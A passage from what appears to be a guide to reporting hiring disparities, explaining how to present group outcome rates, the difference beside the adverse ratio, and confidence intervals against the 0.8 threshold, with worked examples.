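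The two groups' outcome rates come third, because they show which comparison could mislead. If the outcome is rare, the difference between the rates will look small, and if it is common, the reader should also calculate the adverse ratio.

The difference should then appear beside the ratio. The difference gives the size of the shortfall, 45 places among the 150 women, and the ratio gives it as a proportion, half the places they would have had at the men's rate. With more than two groups, the table needs a row for each, including those too small for a reliable ratio.

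The reader should check the intervals before comparing either figure with a threshold. In this example, the whole interval for the ratio lies below 0.8, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the employer's ratio being below that threshold. In the city's culture-fit example, the ratio of 0.82 has an interval from 0.60 to 1.12. Those data are compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage, and the employer would need more applicants to tell which.
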